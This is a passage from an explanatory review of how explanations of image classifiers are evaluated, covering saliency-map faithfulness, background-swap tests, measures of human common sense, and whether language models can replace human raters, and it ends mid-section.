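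Researchers don't always distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) lists IoU, GTC and SC as measures of fidelity, another word for faithfulness. In its mammography example, *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) measures plausibility by overlap with the lesion a radiologist marked. Plausibility is the better term, because a radiologist can mark a lesion without knowing anything about the classifier.

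Judging saliency methods by how well they locate the object can lead researchers to choose the wrong one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses a common test that draws a box around the main highlighted area and counts a success if that box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the object's box. A method with fewer successes may still explain the model better, because the model may have relied on another part of the image. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) warns that a method will do well on such tests if it always biases its scores towards the foreground object, whatever the model does.

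*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* objects that such tests penalise accurate but strange explanations. This objection holds if the aim is to compare saliency methods. If the aim is to measure credibility, a model that recognises dogs by the grass should score low, provided that researchers have separate evidence that the saliency map is faithful to the model. Clark and colleagues' misleading watermark maps are a reason not to assume that it is.

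### Accurate models with different heatmaps

In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) found that accurate models often produce different heatmaps, which suggests that a model can be accurate without using the intended reasons. Their networks predicted people's authenticity ratings for AI-generated images rather than classes, but saliency methods work in much the same way for both.

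The researchers used 1,367 images from a public dataset, each rated by the same 25 people. They took six networks that others had already trained and kept them fixed. They added a small component to each network to turn its features into a rating, and trained this component ten times with different random starting points and divisions of the data.

People disagree about authenticity, so no model could match the average ratings perfectly. When Re Depaolini and Hasson split the raters into random halves, the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.50. A standard correction for the smaller groups gives a reliability of 2 × 0.50 / (1 + 0.50), or about 0.67, for all 25 raters. The square root of this, 0.82, is the *noise ceiling*, the highest correlation with the ratings that a model could be expected to reach. The best network reached 0.63, about 77% of the ceiling.

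| Network | Correlation with authenticity ratings | Correlation after removing the effect of quality | Grad-CAM: correlation between retrained versions | Grad-CAM: IoU of the top 5% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
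| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.46 |

The third column is the clearest evidence against the assumption, and it doesn't depend on heatmaps. People had also rated the quality of each image, and these ratings correlated at 0.84 with the authenticity ratings. After the researchers removed the part of the authenticity ratings and predictions that quality could explain, the two VGG networks' predictions barely matched the ratings. These networks had predicted authenticity about as well as some of the others, but by tracking image quality.

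The last two columns compare Grad-CAM heatmaps from the ten versions of each network. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the features in a late layer of the network. Most networks had very stable maps, but this doesn't show that their reasons were good, since the VGG maps were among the most stable. The comparison also depends on the cut-off for which pixels count as most important. DenseNet161's maps had a correlation of 0.78 but an IoU of 0.41, which means that two versions shared only about 58% of their most important pixels.

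The maps agreed much less across networks. Grad-CAM maps correlated moderately among the four networks other than VGG, but the VGG maps looked different. Another method covered small squares of the image and recorded the change in the predicted rating. Its maps had almost no correlation between networks on average, except between the two VGG networks (0.35). LIME maps also had low correlations. The correlations varied widely around these averages, and for some images the maps agreed closely.

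Re Depaolini and Hasson call this *non-identifiability*, because a model's success at predicting human judgments isn't enough to identify the cues behind them. Under a measure like Shared Interest, models of similar accuracy could therefore get very different scores against the same region marked by people. For example, if two models' maps don't overlap, they can't both cover more than half of that region.

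The result has two possible explanations. The networks may really use different cues, in which case their credibility scores should differ, or some of the maps may be unfaithful, in which case the scores would be misleading. The VGG networks give some support to the first explanation, because they tracked different information from the other networks and their Grad-CAM maps also differed. But the researchers didn't test whether any of the maps were faithful to these networks, so the second explanation remains possible.

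The experiment's results may apply to classifiers only in part. The low correlations for the covered squares may partly reflect noise in individual pixels. LIME's simple model accounted for only about 44% to 60% of the variation in the networks' outputs, so its maps are weak evidence about what the networks used. The stability within each network is probably overstated, because retraining changed only the small added component. Authenticity may also be an unusually hard case, because an image's overall lighting or texture can make it look artificial, whereas an object such as a dog occupies a definite region.

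### How far the defences succeed

A common precaution is to compare explanation maps with the regions people mark only when the model's prediction is correct and confident. *Unifying VXAI* attributes this advice to Fan and colleagues (2022). It keeps classification errors from affecting the evaluation of the explanation, since nobody knows what a faithful map should show when a classifier has confused a truck with a harvester.

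The restriction doesn't remove shortcuts, because a shortcut often leads to a correct and confident answer, as it did for the network that judged a beer's appearance partly by its taste. In the skin-lesion study, the *sufficient context* pictures were by definition all classified correctly, so the restriction would have kept any that were also classified confidently. It would also have discarded the four categories of wrong answers, which can be useful for finding faults in a model.

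The advice works better with artificial data. *Unifying VXAI* lists Fan and colleagues' study among those in which researchers insert a trigger into the input to force a particular answer. If a model confidently gives the forced answer, it has almost certainly used the trigger, so researchers know which region a faithful map should highlight. They can't be as sure with a photograph of a dog, because the dog, its lead and the grass can all lead to the same correct answer.

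Another artificial test places several pictures in a mosaic and checks whether the saliency map for "dog" highlights the tile that contains the dog. This can expose a method that highlights the wrong tile, but not one that highlights the dog when the model relies on the grass in the same tile. *Unifying VXAI* also notes that the reason intended by a synthetic dataset's designers isn't always the only valid one. A saliency method that is faithful on mosaics may also be unfaithful on other images, such as those of skin lesions.

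Researchers can also test the map on the real picture without using a human region. In *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, Tan proposes hiding random parts of a picture thousands of times and recording how much the prediction and the map change. This gives each part of the picture two sensitivities, one for the prediction and one for the map. The score is the rank correlation between them, so it is high if the parts that matter most to the prediction also matter most to the map.

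In a picture of a deer, the prediction was most sensitive to the head and the front of the body. Several saliency methods were also sensitive to the background above the deer. Layer-wise relevance propagation matched the prediction's sensitivity most closely, but it is one of the methods that misled Clark and colleagues about watermarks, so a good result on one picture doesn't show that a method is reliable.

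A high score on Tan's test also doesn't prove that a map is faithful, although the test can reveal that a map is suspect. A map could change a great deal when the deer's head is hidden and still highlight the wrong part of the original picture. Hiding parts of a picture creates images unlike those in training, and a network may react strangely to them. Tan lists this among the known weaknesses of saliency methods.

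Combining models partly addresses the disagreement between networks. When Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the predictions of all 60 trained versions, the correlation with human ratings rose to 0.73, higher than for any single network. They could also produce heatmaps for the combined model by covering parts of the image, but each one took several hours. LIME was faster, but its maps correlated only about 0.5 to 0.6 with the slower ones. A heatmap for the combined model also provides little information about the credibility of a single network that a hospital plans to use.

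Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that their scores inherit any errors in the saliency maps, a caution Boggust also gives in MIT CSAIL's account of the work. But they regard the maps' faithfulness as a separate problem. Even a perfect saliency method would explain one picture at a time, so users would still need a way to find patterns across thousands of them. Their method works with any saliency method, so it should improve as the maps do.

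This defence works if people use the scores to decide which pictures to examine. An unfaithful map then wastes some of their time, or causes them to miss a problem they might have missed anyway. The defence doesn't justify using the scores to accept or reject a model, which is what the dermatologist did. The suspicion about artefacts was good, but confirming it would have required erasing the artefacts from the benign pictures, or adding them to malignant ones, and checking whether the network changed its answers.

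## Tests that change an image's background

To check whether a classifier relied on the grass around a dog, a tester can replace the grass and see whether the answer changes. This is a more direct check than a heatmap, and it avoids the faithfulness problems of saliency maps because it needs no attribution method. Lapuschkin and colleagues ran a small test of this kind by erasing and pasting copyright tags. The human reference is the tester's own judgment that people name the object in a picture and that the scenery behind it shouldn't decide the answer.

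### Taking pictures apart

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to ImageNet in *Noise or Signal*. They built a dataset called ImageNet-9 by grouping some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect, each with 5,045 training and 450 test pictures. They located each object by its ImageNet bounding box or with GrabCut, an algorithm that extracts an object's shape, and then removed or recombined objects and backgrounds.

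The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on a larger set of intact pictures from the same nine classes. Guessing would give 11%.

| Version | Object | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | 96.3% |
| Only-BG-B | Black box | Unchanged | 34.0% |
| Only-BG-T | Covered with strips of the background | Unchanged | 43.6% |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged | 55.8% |
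| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black | 84.1% |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From a picture of the same class | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a picture of a random class | 75.6% |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From the next class in a fixed order | 71.2% |

The network often gave the right answer with no object in the picture. Some of that success comes from clues the editing left behind, such as the object's shape in a silhouette or its size in a covered box. Even a network trained only on objects against black was about 23% accurate on the two versions with covered boxes.

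### The background gap

The network's accuracy was 96.3 − 75.6 = 20.7 percentage points lower on Mixed-Rand than on the original pictures. But cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, which could also confuse a network. Mixed-Same pictures have the same flaws, so Xiao and colleagues used them as the baseline:

BG-gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand = 89.9 − 75.6 = 14.3 points

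The other 6.4 points are lost even when the new background matches the object. The gap slightly understates the effect of a wrong background, because about one in nine random backgrounds comes from the object's own class.

*Inference Dynamics* (2026) uses the same versions in matched pairs, so that the object's pixels, position and size stay fixed and only the background differs. It then repeats the comparison with the background removed, to check that the result doesn't depend on the choice of replacement background.

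In 2020, the gap was 13 to 22 points for networks trained on the nine classes and 6 to 14 for networks trained on all of ImageNet, with ResNet-50 at only 6.0. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain why the ImageNet networks had smaller gaps. Training on finer classes narrowed the gap by 2.3 points, and training on more pictures hardly changed it. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet also did better on backgrounds alone, but they improved faster on the mixed pictures, so their gaps tended to be smaller.

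Training on Mixed-Rand pictures practically removed the gap, with accuracies of 71.3% on Mixed-Same and 71.5% on Mixed-Rand. Accuracy on intact pictures was 73.2%, compared with 86.0% for a network trained on the same number of intact pictures. Most of this 12.8-point drop came from training on pasted pictures. A network trained on Mixed-Same, which was free to use backgrounds, reached only 75.0% on intact pictures, so giving up the background accounts for about two points of the drop.

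### Backgrounds chosen to mislead

Tests with random backgrounds measure a network's average performance. To measure the worst case, Xiao and colleagues searched for a background that would make the network name the background's class instead of the object's, and they found one for 87.5% of the objects. Some backgrounds fooled the network on many objects. One from an insect picture made it answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that weren't insects.

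As with adversarial examples, a person would still name the object in these pictures correctly, but here the change is large and easy to see. This network was right about three times in four when the background was random, so the 87.5% doesn't mean that networks usually fail on a new background. The figure also depends on how many backgrounds the researchers could try, because a larger collection can only make it easier to find one that fools the network.

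Xiao and colleagues also reported that a network trained on ImageNet-9 needed the background for about 35% of the pictures, meaning that it classified the original correctly but the Mixed-Rand version incorrectly. This figure is probably too high, because it attributes all of these errors to the wrong background, when many pictures became harder to classify even with a suitable one. The network's accuracy fell from 86.0% on the originals to 73.8% on Mixed-Same, where the new backgrounds were suitable.

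### Adding noise to one region

*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) kept each picture's background but added noise to it. Its dataset, RIVAL10, has about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes, including birds, cars, frogs and ships. Paid workers outlined each object and marked 18 attributes, such as beaks, wheels and floppy ears.

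For each test picture, the researchers added random noise to the object alone and then to the background alone, at seven strengths. If a_fg is a network's accuracy with a noisy object, a_bg its accuracy with a noisy background and ā the average of the two, its *relative foreground sensitivity* is

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 min(ā, 1 − ā))

A positive score means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background. The denominator is the largest difference possible for the average of the two accuracies, which keeps the score between −1 and 1. Suppose one network is 80% accurate with noisy backgrounds and 60% with noisy objects. Its average is 0.70, so its RFS is 0.20 / (2 × 0.30), or about 0.33. Another network with accuracies of 95% and 85% has a smaller difference but a higher RFS, 0.10 / (2 × 0.10) = 0.5, because the largest possible difference is smaller at its average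 of 0.90.

The researchers took networks that others had trained, froze them and added a final layer for the ten classes. All the resulting classifiers were over 90% accurate on clean pictures. The researchers compared ResNets with vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and relate the patches to one another.

Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest scores, far below ordinary ResNets. SimCLR, which trains a network without labels to give similar representations to two altered views of one picture, had the next lowest. CLIP, which trains a network to match pictures with captions, also lowered the score in both ResNets and transformers. As the noise grew stronger, transformers became relatively less sensitive to the background, while ResNets changed little. Sensitivity also varied by class, and many networks were more sensitive to noise around a ship than on it.

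Adversarial training lowers the score, which is surprising because researchers had linked reliance on backgrounds with vulnerability to attack. Noise can disturb a network without being evidence for any class, so a low RFS alone doesn't prove that the network uses the background as a reason. But adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR also lost the most accuracy when the background was grey, and Xiao and colleagues found that adversarial training did not help with swapped backgrounds. Grad-CAM heatmaps would not have revealed the difference, since their overlap with the object was similar for most networks.

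The researchers also greyed out one attribute at a time, which usually lowered accuracy by less than one point. They took this as a sign that features people find informative matter little to networks. This is weak evidence, because a person would also recognise a bird without its beak from its other attributes, which reveal much of the same information.

### Where current models stand

Background reliance has persisted in newer models. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, replaced the choice between matching and mismatched backgrounds with a graded scale. They filled in the gaps where objects had been to make 1,137 empty scenes, and pasted in objects from 918 ImageNet classes. To measure how related an object's class i is to the scene's original class j, they used the weights u that a trained classifier assigns to each class:

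D(i, j) = 1 − cos(uᵢ, uⱼ)

They rescaled this distance and averaged it over ten classifiers. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower on the least related pairs than on the most related ones, and it dropped for all 35 models tested, including CLIP. On average, six representative models correctly named the missing object in 13.3% of the empty scenes, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among ImageNet's thousand classes.

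The scale comes from classifiers, and nobody has checked it against human judgments of similarity. Distances based on WordNet, a dictionary-like database of word meanings, did not produce the same steady decline. The result therefore shows that accuracy depends on how classifiers group classes, which may not be how people do.

Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, asked whether one set of difficult backgrounds would be difficult for many models. Li used half of a pool of 40 classifiers to find the hardest way to pair eight kinds of object with eight kinds of background, then tested the other half on new photographs. Pasting each object back onto its own background had little net effect on the accuracy of 14 of the tested classifiers. These 14 averaged 50.3% accuracy with random pairings and 43.7% with the hardest pairing. The classifiers that were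 weakest on ImageNet generally lost the most accuracy.

Planes in front of buildings and trucks on the sea accounted for most of the loss. A truck on the sea is odd, but buildings appear in 37% of the plane photographs in COCO, the collection Li used, so strangeness can't be the whole explanation. A building may make a plane harder to pick out without being evidence for another answer.

Models that connect pictures with language also rely on the background. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) tested several such encoders on ImageNet-9, and even the best one lost accuracy when the background changed. In *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), an image-editing model placed objects in 20 kinds of scene, and CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of about 24 points. Accuracy hardly changed for a few classes but fell by more than 50 points for others, so an average can hide a class that the model recognizes almost entirely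 by its usual setting.

Edited pictures may exaggerate the problem, since they can look artificial. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) used real photographs from COCO in which objects were unexpected or missing from their usual surroundings. The 18 vision-language models tested often missed objects that were present or reported ones that weren't, so the artificial look of edited pictures probably doesn't explain the whole effect. However, real photographs give less control, because an unexpected object may also be small or partly hidden.

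These studies don't give a single figure for progress since 2020. Choosing among nine broad classes is much easier than choosing among a thousand, so the drops aren't comparable with the original gap. Vision-language models released since 2025 may do better on *ORIC*.

### What a changed background can reveal

If changing only the background changes the classifier's answer, the answer depended on something in the background. But replacing a beach, for example, removes the sand, water, horizon and bright light together, so the test doesn't show which of them mattered.

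A background test also can't show how the background affected the answer. Bersch and colleagues looked inside a vision transformer and found mistakes in which many patches still pointed to the correct object. In nearly all of these cases, the right class was among the network's top five answers. The network had evidently detected the object but failed to combine the evidence into the right answer. In other mistakes, there was little trace of the object in any patch. Both kinds of mistake look the same in a test that records only answers.

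An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. A classifier might have learned to recognise a dog from either its face or the grass, so replacing the grass would change nothing while the face was still visible. Another classifier might ignore every background but rely on a shortcut inside the object's outline, such as a dog's collar. Both classifiers could have a background gap of zero.

The tester has to think of a feature before changing it. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) starts instead from mistakes that GPT-4o made on questions about real pictures. People and language models picked out the mistakes that seemed to come from misleading associations, and the paper tested those suspicions with synthetic pictures. This produced 124 kinds of association, far more than a tester would probably list in advance. The best of 15 vision-language models answered only 37.1% of the resulting questions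 correctly, partly because the questions came from another strong model's failures. The method would also miss any shortcut that had so far led only to right answers.

### When context is a good reason

People use backgrounds too, so a model that never used context would be less like a person. Mahmud, Barua and colleagues (2026), in *Commonsense Reasoning in Computer Vision*, give the example of a zebra that is mostly hidden, with only faint stripes visible. A person would look at the vegetation and the nearby animals to work out what it is. Xiao and colleagues likewise accept that a background may be necessary when an object is blurred or distorted.

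A classifier can reasonably use the background, but it can also give it too much weight. Suppose a picture shows either a fish or a bird, both equally likely beforehand. The animal's sharp outline is 1,000 times as likely if it is a fish, while the branches behind it are 10 times as likely if it is a bird. If the two clues are independent once the class is known, the odds are 1,000 to 10, or 100 to 1, in favour of a fish. If blurring the picture reduces the outline's support for a fish to 3 to 1, the odds become 10 to 3 in favour of a bird. A sensible viewer uses the branches both times, but they change the answer only when the picture is blurred. A classifier that labels the sharp picture a bird has given the branches too much weight.

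By this standard, the failures on ImageNet-9 are mostly bad reasoning, since people can recognise the objects in most ImageNet pictures. Xiao and colleagues conclude that their models seem to rely on backgrounds more than people do. That is plausible, but they didn't test people on the mixed pictures. Some of the pasted objects may be so unclear that people would make mistakes too. If so, the right target for a model would be the gap measured in people rather than zero.

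Whether context is useful also depends on where the classifier will be used. Mahmud and colleagues describe a horse with zebra-like stripes on its face, standing near other horses on a ranch. The ranch is a good reason to answer "horse", unless it also keeps zebras. A swap test can measure how much a classifier relies on the background, but it can't determine whether the background is a sensible clue or a shortcut in the place where the classifier will be used.

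## How common sense is measured, and whether language models can stand in for people

A tester who swaps backgrounds relies on personal judgment about what should decide an answer. Other measures of credibility rely more broadly on human common sense. Both approaches assume that people mostly agree, and the usual definition of common sense, "what all sensible people know", doesn't help test that assumption. CSSLab's *How “Common” is Common Sense?* points out that the definition is circular, because the only evidence that someone is sensible is that they have common sense.

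In *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (2024), Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts, of the same laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, avoid circularity by making no assumption about who is sensible. In their framework, a claim is common sense within a population to the extent that people agree about it and know that others agree.

### Consensus and awareness

Participants answer two questions about each claim: whether they agree with it, and whether they think most other people would. If p is the share who agree, the claim's *consensus* is

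c = 2|p − 0.5|

This is 0 when people split evenly and 1 when they are unanimous. Because of the absolute value, a claim that everyone rejects has as much consensus as one that everyone accepts. The claim's *awareness*, a, is the share of people who correctly predict the majority's answer. Its *commonsensicality* is the geometric mean of the two:

m = √(c × a)

Suppose 90% of people agree with a claim and 70% expect most others to agree. Then c = 0.8, a = 0.7 and m = √0.56, or about 0.75. An ordinary average would give about the same result here, but the two methods differ when one score is low. If people split evenly, m is zero however well they predict each other, while the average could be as high as 0.5.

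Consensus seems more important than awareness for credibility, since a reason is acceptable to people if they would accept it when asked. Awareness matters when nobody asks them. For example, a researcher who decides alone that grass is a bad reason to answer "dog" is predicting the majority's view, and awareness measures how often such predictions are right.

Whiting and Watts recruited 2,046 US residents online to rate 4,407 claims. The claims came from news articles, campaign emails, books of aphorisms, two AI collections of everyday knowledge and statements that people wrote for the study. Each participant rated 50 claims, so each claim had only about 23 raters, which makes low consensus scores partly noise. Even if a population were evenly split on a claim, random groups of 23 people would have an average consensus score of about 0.17.

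### How much people share

CSSLab's *Commonsensicality* reports that people agreed most on plain, factual statements about the physical world. Liu's (2024) slides, *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, add that claims about technology, natural science and geography scored higher than claims about philosophy, social science and religion. People predicted each other's views on technical topics almost perfectly on average, but overestimated how many others would agree with religious claims.

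Demographic factors such as age, income and political leaning had little effect on a person's score, but people who were good at reading others' emotions scored higher. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues, however, found modest differences between demographic groups in the words they marked.

Even when most people agree with each claim in a set, few may agree with all of them. If 90% of people accept each of twenty unrelated claims, only about 12% accept all twenty. Whiting and Watts therefore also measure *pq common sense*, where p is the fraction of people who give the same responses to a fraction q of the claims. In a sample of 50 claims, about 8% of people shared a quarter of them, and almost nobody shared half. People shared a claim only if their answers to both questions matched, which is a stricter test than holding the same opinion.

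These fractions depend on a classifier that the researchers trained to predict missing ratings, because the 102,300 actual ratings cover only about 1% of all possible pairs of person and claim. Liu notes that the classifier tended to overestimate agreement, so the true overlap may be even smaller.

The findings are encouraging for references that consist of simple physical facts, such as that birds have beaks, but less so for references for hate speech or the tone of a review. A long list of "common sense" reasons may also match almost no one's views in full, even if most people accept each reason.

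### Language models as survey respondents

In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026) asked 35 language models the same two questions about each of the 4,407 claims. The models ranged from an 80-million-parameter version of Flan-T5 to the 180-billion-parameter Falcon-180B, and included versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5, Claude 3 and Gemini.

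A respondent's consensus score is the share of claims on which their own opinion matches the human majority. Their awareness score is the share on which they correctly predict that majority. Someone who matches the majority on 40 of 50 claims and predicts it correctly on 35 scores 0.8 for consensus and 0.7 for awareness, which gives a commonsensicality of about 75%. To compare a model with a person, the researchers scored both on the 50 claims the person had rated.

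The models' average score was 71.9%, and 25 of the 35 ranked below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3% and outscored 64.5% of the participants. Claude 3 Opus outscored only about a third. Flan-T5-XXL, an older and much smaller model, scored 80.4%, almost the same as the best version of GPT-4 (80.6%). Within model families, models ten times larger scored 8.6 percentage points higher on average. But across 24 models, there was no significant link between commonsensicality and how often users preferred a model's answers in a public contest.

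The comparison slightly favors people, because each participant's vote helped decide the majority. The results held when Nguyen and colleagues corrected for this with another formula. Each person's score is based on only 50 claims, so luck alone can move it by several points. Most of the models are several generations old, so the ranking is a poor guide to current ones.

A more basic problem is that this score assumes each claim has a single right answer, which the researchers set out to avoid. Of the 21 people who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed. Claude 3 Opus disagreed, as did the other 9 people, and lost credit. Another 21 raters could easily have produced the opposite majority. Yet this claim counts as much toward the score as one that everybody accepts.

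### Reproducing the spread of opinion

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether a model can reproduce a population's disagreements. They treated the probability that a model answers "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would answer "yes". For the claim "Experience is imperative to run a country", the results were:

| Population | Agree | Expect others to agree | Consensus | Commonsensicality |
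|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 people | 86% | 95% | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Simulated with GPT-3.5 | 95% | 40% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The simulated population agreed with the claim more strongly than the real one, yet most of its members expected others to reject it.

Across all the claims, commonsensicality scores from the best simulated populations correlated at 0.43 with those from people. For a human baseline, the researchers split the participants into random halves, whose scores correlated at 0.60.

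That baseline makes the models look better than they are, because each half supplied only about 12 ratings per claim, while the researchers compared the models with all 23. The correction used earlier for the authenticity ratings gives a reliability of 0.75 for the full group and a noise ceiling of about 0.87. These figures are approximate because consensus isn't a simple average of ratings, but they put the best model at about half the ceiling. A statistical combination of all 35 models explained 36% of the variation in the human scores, while no single model explained more than 17%.

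Newer models weren't always better. The correlation was 0.33 for GPT-3.5 but 0.13 for GPT-4o. One likely reason is that companies train chat models to give the answers people prefer, which pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1. A model that answers "yes" with a probability of 0.99 simulates an almost unanimous population, even when real people are divided. Some models also differed from people in which kinds of belief were most widely shared. People agreed more about literal statements than about figures of speech, whereas the population simulated with Gemini Pro 1.0 agreed more about figures of speech.

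A researcher who replaced a panel of annotators with one of these models would therefore lose much of the information about where people disagree. But the claims were general statements, and judging an explanation is a different task, so this result may not carry over.

### Models as judges of explanations

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested whether multimodal language models, which accept text and images, can replace people in studies of explanations. They adapted five published human studies and ran 14 models through them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus. They required the models only to put the explanations in the same order as people did, not to give the same ratings.

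They justify this with an analogy to two badly calibrated thermometers, which can still identify the warmer of two rooms. Suppose people rate explanation A at 5.0 and explanation B at 4.5 on average. If a model overrates A by 1.0 and B by 0.8, its ratings are 6.0 and 5.3, and the order is right. If it overrates A by 0.2 and B by 0.9, they are 5.2 and 5.4, and the order is wrong. In general, the order is safe if

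|ε(A) − ε(B)| < |μ(A) − μ(B)|

where μ is the average human rating and ε is the model's error for that explanation. Models are therefore most useful when the difference between two explanations is large, which is also when a small human study would be enough to find it.

The table gives the average rank correlation between the models and the human results, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

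| Task in the human study | What the researchers compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Rate interest in a recommended film | Six ways of presenting the recommendation | 0.76 |
| Learn to predict blood alcohol | Two kinds of explanation, and none | 0.71 |
| Classify cases with an AI's help | Two kinds of explanation, and no AI | 0.67 |
| Improve a classifier's training data | Three dashboards | 0.57 |
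| Rate advice after a loan refusal | Costly and cheap changes | 0.51 |

The overall average correlation was 0.65, ranging from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini. These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear, because three of the five tasks have only three conditions to rank. Of the six possible orders, one gives a correlation of 1 and two give 0.5, so a random order has a positive correlation half the time. The teaching task provides better evidence, since eight of the 14 models reproduced the human order exactly, although similar models may succeed or fail together.

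Models that matched people on one task didn't always match them on another. Claude 4.8 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet matched the human order exactly for teaching and for classifying with help, but their correlation with the human order for improving training data was −0.5. On a text version of the classification task, the models were so accurate without help that explanations had little room to improve their results. Kenny and colleagues moved that test to an appendix, so it doesn't count towards the average.

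The models also didn't do quite the same tasks as the people. In the teaching task, for example, Kenny and colleagues replaced the blood-alcohol data with invented data, because the models had probably seen the real formula in training.

The five tasks concern whether an explanation is useful or persuasive. None measures credibility, and a bad reason can be both useful and persuasive. Kenny and colleagues recommend using models to complement human studies, for instance to choose which explanations to test on people, and don't propose replacing the people. This is sensible because a mistake at this stage only leads to a wasted or missed test.

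### Rationales that change people's minds

Human judges have a weakness too, because reading an explanation can change what they consider reasonable. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions from two common-sense tests, Social IQA and CommonsenseQA, and used the official answer and one wrong answer from each question. For each answer, GPT-4o wrote one rationale arguing that it was plausible and another arguing that it wasn't.

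People then rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading the rationale in favor, the one against, or both. Five people rated each combination, giving 3,000 new judgments. The researchers compared these with earlier ratings of the same answers without rationales, and repeated the experiment with 17 language models. The table shows the change in the average rating. It leaves out OpenAI's models because they might favor rationales written by GPT-4o.

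| Answer and rationale | People, Social IQA | People, CommonsenseQA | Models, Social IQA | Models, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in favor | −0.26 | −0.44 | +0.42 | +0.31 |
| Correct, against | −1.39 | −1.08 | −1.09 | −1.21 |
| Correct, both | −0.75 | −0.65 | −0.32 | −0.36 |
| Wrong, in favor | +0.47 | +0.45 | +0.82 | +0.92 |
| Wrong, against | −0.49 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.47 |
| Wrong, both | +0.05 | −0.17 | +0.22 | +0.30 |

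Arguments against correct answers had the largest effect, lowering people's ratings by more than a point. The rationales drew attention to circumstances in which the answer would be more or less likely, such as a dropped glass landing on a rubber mat, but contained no new evidence about the situation.

Surprisingly, arguments for correct answers also lowered people's ratings. Palta and colleagues suggest that people expect a speaker to say no more than necessary. When readers see a long argument that something obvious is plausible, they may conclude that it is only plausible and start to doubt it. Different people gave the earlier ratings, so the two groups may also have used the scale differently. That can't explain the whole pattern, because ratings of wrong answers rose or fell depending on which rationale people read.

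Reading rationales in favor of an answer also made people worse at telling good answers from bad ones. On Social IQA, correct answers originally scored about 1.76 points higher than wrong ones, and the gap fell to 1.03 after people read these rationales. On CommonsenseQA, it fell from 1.94 to 1.05.

Any measure of credibility that shows people an explanation and then asks whether the reasons are good has a weakness. A fluent argument may raise people's opinion of a bad reason, so the score partly measures how persuasive the text is. The same problem can arise when annotators check rationales drafted by a language model, as they did for the sentiment and grammar texts in *Learning to Explain*. If the draft influences the annotators, their approval is no longer an independent human reference. Researchers can keep the reference independent by having people mark their own reasons before they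 see any text from a model.

Using models as judges wouldn't avoid the problem. After reading arguments for wrong answers, the models in the table raised their ratings of those answers almost twice as much as people did. They also reacted to arguments for correct answers in the opposite direction from people, so their ratings wouldn't have predicted how people respond to a rationale.

### Classifiers that explain themselves in words

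The influence of written reasons matters more when the classifier writes them. A multimodal model can label a picture and give reasons for the label in the same answer, so researchers no longer need a heatmap to get an explanation.

*Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) studied four such models on pictures of flowers, pets, textures and everyday objects. Each prompt contained one or five labelled examples from each of two to four classes, followed by a new picture to classify. The models had to give either a label alone or a label with a short explanation in ordinary language, a list of visible features, or a set of if-then rules. The most demanding task used description logic, a formal language in which the model had to define each class by its features, then state which features the new picture has, and finally derive the label.

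| Requested output | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 VL 8B | Llama 4 Scout | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 96.9% | 94.4% | 95.1% | 88.5% | 93.8% |
| Ordinary language | 97.2% | 94.1% | 92.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| List of features | 96.9% | 93.1% | 93.8% | 88.5% | 93.1% |
| If-then rules | 95.8% | 94.4% | 92.4% | 86.5% | 92.3% |
| Description logic | 96.2% | 92.4% | 83.0% | 88.9% | 90.1% |

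There is little sign that explaining a decision in ordinary language makes the classifiers that Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues tested less accurate. Average accuracy was 0.2 points lower with such an explanation, well within the margin of error, and Llama 4 Scout was slightly more accurate. Most of the fall under description logic came from Qwen3 VL 8B, a small model that lost 12 points, while the other three lost an average of 0.8. The researchers conclude that deciding and explaining together is harder than deciding alone, but the table supports only the narrower conclusion that formal logic is hard for at least one small model.

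A model could name a flower correctly and still miscount its petals, so the researchers measured the quality of the explanations separately. They had another language model, a version of GPT-5 mini, score each explanation from 1 to 5 on nine metrics. The table compares ordinary language with description logic.

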